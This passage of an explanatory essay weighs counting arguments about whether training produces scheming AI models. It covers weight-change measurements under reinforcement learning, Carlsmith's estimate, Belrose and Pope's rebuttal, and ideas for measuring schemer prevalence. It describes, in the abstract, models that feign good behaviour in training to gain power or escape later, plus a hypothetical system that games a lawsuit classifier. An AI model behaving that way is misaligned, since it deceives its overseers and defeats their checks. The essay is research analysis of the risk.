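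The extra movement did some harm, though. Over the four tasks, accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 77.5 to 73.8 percent with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3 percent with GRPO. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports similar forgetting in Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose weights moved about 1000 times as far with evolution strategies as with GRPO.

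Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, usually moves the weights farther than reinforcement learning does. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) measures this movement by adding up the absolute changes in the weights and dividing by the sum of the absolute weights before and after training. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the ratio was 0.0014 after reinforcement learning and 0.0094 after supervised fine-tuning. *GRRR* (2026) finds that when the two are run in sequence, the supervised stage accounts for most of the total movement. According to *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), reinforcement learning changes a model's internal features so little that a linear approximation describes the model well, as in the lazy regime.

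### Do most weights stay where they were?

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Only 5 to 30 percent of the weights had changed, whereas supervised fine-tuning changed 85 to 94 percent. The changes were spread over nearly all the weight matrices, and the updates had almost full rank. The paper suggests that reinforcement learning changes few weights because it trains mostly on text similar to what the model already writes.

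Later work attributes much of this pattern to rounding. Many models store weights in bfloat16, a format with two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99 percent of weights receive a nonzero gradient at each step, but a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight is lost to rounding. A weight of 0.02 has to change by about 0.00008, and a typical step is around 0.000003, so it takes about 26 steps in the same direction to change the bfloat16 value. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) likewise found that the apparent sparsity in a model with 30 billion weights came from converting the weights to lower precision.

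Using a test of change suited to bfloat16, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Path Not Taken* that between 36 and 92 percent of weights stayed the same after reinforcement learning. This sparsity largely disappeared at a higher learning rate, but they argue that rounding only partly explains it. Five training runs from the same model, with different data and algorithms, changed overlapping sets of weights. In one query matrix, the average overlap was 0.58, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. The pretrained model therefore partly determines where the visible changes occur.

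The share of weights counted as changed also depends on the threshold. In a model with 14.8 billion weights, *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that reinforcement learning moved no weight by more than 1 percent of the standard deviation of its matrix. A threshold of 1 percent would therefore count no weights as changed, although the model had learned.

### The centre comes from training

Gan and Isola repeated their sampling experiment with a small network that predicts how a curve continues. They trained one copy on many kinds of curve, including lines, sine waves and square waves, trained another on lines only, and left a third untrained. Then they drew 1000 perturbations of each copy's weights and looked for perturbed networks that continued a particular straight line correctly.

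Different perturbations of the copy trained on many curves continued the line in different ways, and the best were close to correct. The copy trained only on lines was already nearly perfect, so perturbations couldn't improve it. Small perturbations of the untrained copy had almost no effect, and larger ones gave varied predictions, none of them good. Language models followed the same pattern. RandOpt scored close to zero on Countdown when it started from untrained weights, whatever the model's size, and it did not improve a pretrained GPT-2 with 0.1 billion weights.

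*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) added Gaussian noise to the weights of models at different stages of pretraining. The same noise damaged a model's predictions more the longer the model had trained, and beyond some point, further pretraining made the perturbed model worse overall. Solution density may therefore depend on the amount of training as well as on model size.

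Random draws near a pretrained model can be informative, but only because training has already moved the weights into that region. Suppose a model has 7 billion weights, initialized with a standard deviation of 0.02. By Vershynin's bound, a new random initialization lands within a distance of 420 of any given pretrained weight vector with a probability below 10^−2,600,000,000. Sampling around that vector can measure how common a behaviour is among slight variations of one trained model, but not how often pretraining would produce a model with that behaviour.

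## What follows for counting arguments about scheming?

One argument for expecting scheming (behaving well in training to gain power or pursue other goals later) is that far more goals would lead an AI to scheme than would lead it to behave well for other reasons. How much this matters depends on how closely training resembles a random draw from the networks that fit the training data. Researchers have tested this resemblance only in small networks and for much simpler behaviours than scheming.

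### Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, considers a model that has coherent goals and understands how its training works. Suppose training rewards it for collecting gold coins. Four kinds of model would score well:

- A model that wants gold coins.
- A model that wants something that almost always comes with gold coins in training.
- A model that wants the reward itself.
- A schemer, which wants something else in the long run and collects coins because doing well in training will help it gain power.

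A model that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal to score well in training, but a schemer could have almost any goal, such as making paperclips or increasing happiness, as long as scheming is a good way to achieve it. In this sense there are more high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers, so we should expect SGD to produce a schemer, other things being equal. This argument counts only models that do well in training, so it concerns draws conditioned on high scores rather than unconditional draws.

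Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument, and he is unsure how to justify its last step. That step would follow if SGD were equally likely to pick each high-scoring model, but SGD may favour one kind over another. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, someone who prefers Mexican food may still eat at a Mexican restaurant. He also notes that there are infinitely many possible goals, so the "count" is really a measure.

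Even if there are 2^100 scheming goals for every other goal, the imbalance might not matter much. Carlsmith points out that if each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 extra steps would be enough to overcome it, and a large training run may have a million steps. But those steps have to remove schemers in particular, and nothing would make them do so if schemers score just as well as other models. Carlsmith suggests that schemers might score worse because they have to spend effort on planning and on looking for chances to escape.

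He is instead persuaded by a looser argument, which he calls the hazy counting argument. Since a model could end up as a schemer in many ways, the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a strong reason to think training would avoid it. He describes this argument as unprincipled and informal. Overall, he estimates a probability of about 25 percent that a goal-directed model somewhat more capable than humans, trained by standard methods on long, realistic tasks, would be scheming. In summing up his report, he asks why we would assume that training had produced anything else, if schemers perform almost optimally and so many goals lead to scheming.

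### The same reasoning predicts memorization

Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that an argument of the same form leads to a false conclusion. A network that generalizes has to give the right answers on new inputs, while one that only memorizes its training data can give any answers. There are therefore more ways to memorize than to generalize, so by this reasoning we should expect SGD to produce networks that fail on new data.

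Their example is a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training data. Only about one in 10^185,000,000 of these gets more than half of the other problems right. If SGD picked uniformly among these functions, we would never see a network generalize, but networks do generalize.

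Networks can represent bad solutions, so an inability to do so is not the reason. Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks classified almost all their training data correctly but did no better than chance on new data. Many were close in weight space to the network that ordinary SGD found, which was 98.5 percent accurate on new data. Two networks can therefore be close in weight space and still behave differently outside the training set.

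Belrose and Pope argue that counting arguments for scheming fail because they rely on the principle of indifference, which gives every possible outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. The probabilities depend on how we divide up the outcomes. If the outcomes are "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event has a probability of 50 percent. Dice should often come to rest on a corner if all their orientations are equally likely.

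*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem. The paradox concerns the probability that a random chord (a line between two points on a circle) is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning here until we specify how the chord is drawn. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the two end points at random, 1/2 if we choose the chord's distance from the center at random, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random inside the circle.

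Belrose and Pope also doubt that it makes sense to count goals. It would make most sense if a model had a separate "goal slot" whose contents could be almost anything. They think trained networks are more likely to learn a collection of habits, which people may then describe as a goal. In one of their examples, a hospital uses a language model to propose plans for operations and a classifier to pick the plan least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If the model proposes a huge number of plans, they expect the system to find ones that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital's managers, although that might also prevent lawsuits.

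*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) concludes that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 percent or less. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) concludes that the counting argument provides almost no evidence. But removing an argument for scheming doesn't by itself make scheming improbable. An estimate as low as 0.1 percent needs evidence that training avoids schemers, which the first essay gives only briefly.

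Carlsmith replied that before seeing any evidence, it would have been reasonable to give memorization substantial weight too. Learning that SGD avoids memorization is evidence about scheming only if the two share a property that SGD disfavours, and he asked his critics to name it. His reply seems right, but it leaves the counting argument with no record of success, since the argument was wrong in the one case where we know the answer.

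AviS, a commenter on LessWrong, argues that generalization is a poor test case for counting arguments, since engineers chose SGD because it generalizes. On this view, other counting arguments about SGD might still work. The sampling experiments partly answer this objection, because guess and check also does much better than chance on new images in many networks, and nobody chose that method for its ability to generalize. The choice of optimizer therefore can't be the only reason the memorization argument fails.

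### Counting functions or counting programs

Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, replied that the essay makes "a subtle but basic mathematical mistake". He argued that Belrose and Pope count functions when they should count the programs or weight settings that produce them. Many more programs or weight settings produce a simple function than a complex one, because much of the program can contain anything without changing the function.

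Suppose programs are 20 bits long and the training data are points on a straight line. A program that begins with a certain 5 bits draws the line and ignores its other 15. A program that begins with a certain 12 bits stores the training points and uses its other 8 to determine its output elsewhere.

| | Straight line | Memorization |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | 1 | 256 |
| Programs | 32,768 | 256 |

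Memorizing functions outnumber the line by 256 to 1, but programs that compute the line outnumber memorizing programs by 128 to 1. Spare weights have the same effect in a neural network. In the earlier example, a function that needed only three hidden units had a far larger initialization measure than one that needed all 100.

Counting programs removes the false prediction about memorization, but it doesn't necessarily remove the prediction of scheming. In a later comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes argues that counting and simplicity are two forms of the same argument. A program containing "the goal is helpfulness" needs bits to specify "helpfulness", whereas one containing only "the goal is" can take its goal from whatever random bits come next. If the model is able to scheme, it will give the right answers in training with almost any goal.

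Nobody knows how many bits a benign goal or scheming takes in a real network, but suppose a benign goal takes 30 bits to specify, a schemer can use almost any pattern in those 30 bits, and scheming takes k additional bits of machinery. Schemers are then about 2^(30−k) times as common as non-schemers. If k is 20, they are about 1000 times as common, and if k is 40, they are about 1/1000 as common.

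Byrnes thinks k should be small for a powerful AI, because a system that can plan and deceive already has most of the machinery. Carlsmith points out that a schemer's simpler goal may also save only a few bits. Any capable model has to represent concepts such as honesty and reward in detail, so a non-schemer may need only a few extra bits to point to one of them. He guesses that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning substantially outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal.

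Belrose objected in the discussion that results about programs of varying length may not carry over to neural networks, because training adjusts the weights of a network whose size and running time are fixed. Belrose would use the actual initialization distribution as the measure, and would no longer call the result a counting argument, since it doesn't rely on the principle of indifference. The claim that schemers have a larger measure than non-schemers among the networks that fit the training data would then be empirical, and could easily be false.

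Hubinger said he would be happy to run the argument over the weights of real networks, but he didn't think anyone understood that space well enough to do so effectively. When Belrose suggested using the Gaussian process that describes very wide random networks, Hubinger agreed that this was the kind of argument he liked, but said it is hard to connect such low-level properties of a network with something like deception. They agreed about which measure would be better, but still disagreed about how much evidence the simpler models provide.

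### The argument in terms of weights

Using the initialization measure, we can restate the argument in four steps:

1. Choose a probability distribution over weight vectors, such as the initialization distribution.
2. Keep only the weight vectors that fit the training data to a stated tolerance.
3. Compare the measure of the schemers among them with the measure of the non-schemers.
4. Assume that training produces schemers and non-schemers in the same proportions.

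Much can change between these steps, as in the three-weight network from the beginning. There, "always 0" and AND both fit the training data and differ only on (1,1), which can stand for a situation that never comes up in training or testing.

| Method | Share of networks that compute AND |
|---|---|
| Count the functions that fit | 50% |
| Draw weights and keep those that fit | 7% |
| Train for a long time by gradient descent | 0% |

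Counting functions gave a badly wrong estimate here, and the conditioned draw was much closer. But unwanted behaviour can also become more common at each step. If the right answer for (1,1) were 1, the network would be wrong in 50, then 93, then 100 percent of cases.

If training doesn't preserve the proportions, Scherlis and Belrose's identity corrects the last step by multiplying the ratio of the two regions' measures by the ratio of the densities that training gives them. The counting argument combines an estimate of the first ratio with an assumption that the second is not small enough to cancel it.

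### The choice of measure

For a network trained from random weights, the initialization distribution is the obvious choice of measure for a counting argument. Carlsmith notes that literally counting weight settings is also possible, since computers store numbers in a finite format. A commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* imagines all the possible weight settings of a very large transformer and expects only a vanishingly small fraction of the superintelligent ones to be friendly.

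Such a count describes networks that nobody would initialize. In the standard 32-bit format, about half of the numbers it can represent are larger than 1 in magnitude, and about a quarter are larger than 10^19. A weight drawn with a standard deviation of 0.02 is practically never larger than 0.2. The post's author replied by analogy that most DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse might produce no legs, but evolution made legs common anyway.

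The choice is harder for language models. Hubinger is mainly worried about scheming that arises after pretraining. Training at that stage starts from a single weight vector, not from a random draw on a shell, so runs may differ only in the data, their order and the random choices made during training. We could add random noise to the pretrained weights, but that would sample only models near the pretrained one, and we would have to choose the amount of noise ourselves.

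Long training can also move weights far outside the thin shell, as it did for some Pythia matrices, and a random draw would be extremely unlikely to produce such weights. This matters for the counting argument only if it affects schemers and non-schemers differently. If both kinds of network need equally long weight vectors, the penalty for length cancels out of the ratio of schemers to non-schemers.

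### Which networks count as fitting the data?

This comparison with random draws needs only the ratio of schemers to non-schemers among networks that fit the data, so the tiny probability of randomly drawing a trained language model doesn't refute it. If the schemers that fit the data had a measure of 10^−1,000,000 and the non-schemers 10^−1,000,003, schemers would still be 1000 times as common in the low-loss set.

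For the same reason, neither a short nor a long distance from the initial weights shows which of two sets of solutions has the larger measure. If the distance is long, the isoperimetric inequality can give an upper limit on the measure of a set of solutions. But to compare two sets, we would also need a lower limit on the measure of at least one of them, which distance doesn't provide.

The tolerance can change the ratio, though, if scheming makes a model even slightly worse at its task. A Bayesian posterior multiplies each network's prior probability by e^(−total loss), so a 2^100 advantage for schemers would disappear if their total loss were about 69 nats higher. For a language model trained on a billion tokens, that is 0.00000007 nats per token, too small to see on a graph of the loss. With a fixed tolerance of 0.01 nats per token, the same difference would have almost no effect. Real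 training matches neither rule exactly, so we don't know how strongly it penalizes such a small difference in loss.

Counting arguments also have to limit the low-loss set to models that could scheme at all. Carlsmith's 25 percent estimate applies only to models that have goals and understand their situation. If most networks that fit the data have no long-term goals, schemers could greatly outnumber the goal-directed non-schemers and still be rare overall.

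### Is scheming common among networks that fit?

Random networks that fit their training data often do well on new examples. This is good evidence against uniform counting over functions, but little evidence about scheming. The new examples in the sampling experiments resemble the training examples, so a schemer would do well on them too. It would behave differently only when it detected a real opportunity, which an ordinary test set does not contain.

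What we need to know is whether random weights favour networks that behave well only until such an opportunity comes. Belrose and Pope give some reasons to think they don't:

- Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little. A schemer has to change its behaviour completely in response to subtle signs that it is no longer being tested.
- Deep networks behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, and the long chains of reasoning that scheming seems to require would be hard to fit into a shallow network.

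Both points are some evidence against scheming arising by accident in a simple network, but they are less convincing for a capable agent. Any useful agent has to change its behaviour completely in response to small details, such as the word "not" in an instruction. Current language models can also write out long chains of reasoning, so they don't need to do all their reasoning in one pass through the network. Carlsmith adds that a schemer's behaviour may be less irregular than it looks, because it pursues the same goal before and after the opportunity arises.

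An experiment by Langosco and colleagues, raised in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, shows how a little data can change which solution a network learns. They trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level, and it learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Putting the coin in random places in a few percent of the training levels fixed this. Countless other rules also fitted the new data, but the agent learned the intended one. Byrnes replies that this agent was far too simple to scheme. Varied training data can rule out a simple wrong goal because the agent acts on it openly, but a schemer would give the right answers on the new data too.

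Chance could also determine some behaviour that the training data don't, as it did in Belrose and Scherlis's small classifier, but training would presumably have to produce most of the mechanisms behind scheming.

### Does training keep the proportions?

Even if schemers filled most of the low-loss set, training might rarely reach them. Gradient descent found each kind of network roughly in proportion to its share of that set in Mingard and colleagues' experiments with clean data, but not in Pakman and colleagues' binary networks. The mismatch weakens the counting argument, but it doesn't show whether training would favour schemers or avoid them.

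AviS asks why different optimizers generalize differently if volume explains generalization. The same question applies to scheming. If one optimizer or batch size produced schemers more often than another, volume alone could not explain the difference, because it doesn't depend on the optimizer or batch size.

Carlsmith's report also covers arguments that depend on the path of training. In one, a model picks up a long-term goal before it understands that it is in training, and later starts to scheme for that goal. In another, training turns a model into a schemer because a scheming goal is the nearest one that earns the highest reward. Both arguments are stronger if there are many possible scheming goals, since one is then more likely to be close by. But they depend on which goals gradient descent can reach in small steps, so the volume of each kind of solution matters less.

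### What would measure the ratio?

The two sides are closer than the size of the numbers in this subject might suggest. Probabilities of 25 percent and 0.1 percent correspond to odds of 1 to 3 and 1 to 999, which differ by a factor of 333, or about 8 bits. The local volume of Pythia 31M is estimated at 1 in 10^(3.6×10^8). To detect a factor of 333 between two such volumes, we would need to know each exponent to about one part in 140 million. Current estimates may be wrong by a large fraction of the exponent.

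However, the true ratio is unlikely to be near 1. If one region were wider than another by one part in a million in each of 31 million directions, it would have about 29 trillion times the volume. So if volume determines whether training produces a schemer, either almost all training runs of a given kind would produce schemers or almost none would. An estimate such as Carlsmith's 25 percent then makes more sense as uncertainty about which of these is true than as the share of runs that would produce schemers.

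Nobody appears to have measured this ratio. The closest attempts compare individual networks. Poisoned image classifiers had smaller local volumes than ordinary ones by the end of training. This is mildly encouraging, but the poisoned classifiers also did badly on ordinary new images, which a schemer would not. EleutherAI's test did poorly at separating deliberately misaligned language models from aligned ones. Even a precise result for two models would leave out all the other regions of weight space that contain schemers or non-schemers.

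A small version of the experiment seems possible. Researchers could train a network on images that never contain a certain mark, then use the Wang–Landau algorithm to estimate what fraction of the networks that fit the data change their answers when the mark appears. They could compare this fraction with how often gradient descent produces such networks. This would test whether hidden, conditional behaviour is common among random solutions and whether it is equally common among trained ones. But a network small enough for this method has no goals and no awareness of being in training, so the result would apply to scheming only by analogy.

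Counting training runs would avoid the problem of estimating volumes. If each run independently had a 25 percent chance of producing a schemer, 11 runs in a row without one would happen only about 4 percent of the time. It would take about 3000 runs without a schemer to support a figure below 0.1 percent with similar confidence. If the 25 percent instead reflects uncertainty about whether nearly all runs produce schemers, one run would be almost as informative as 11. Either way, researchers would need a test that reliably detects scheming even though a schemer would try to hide it.
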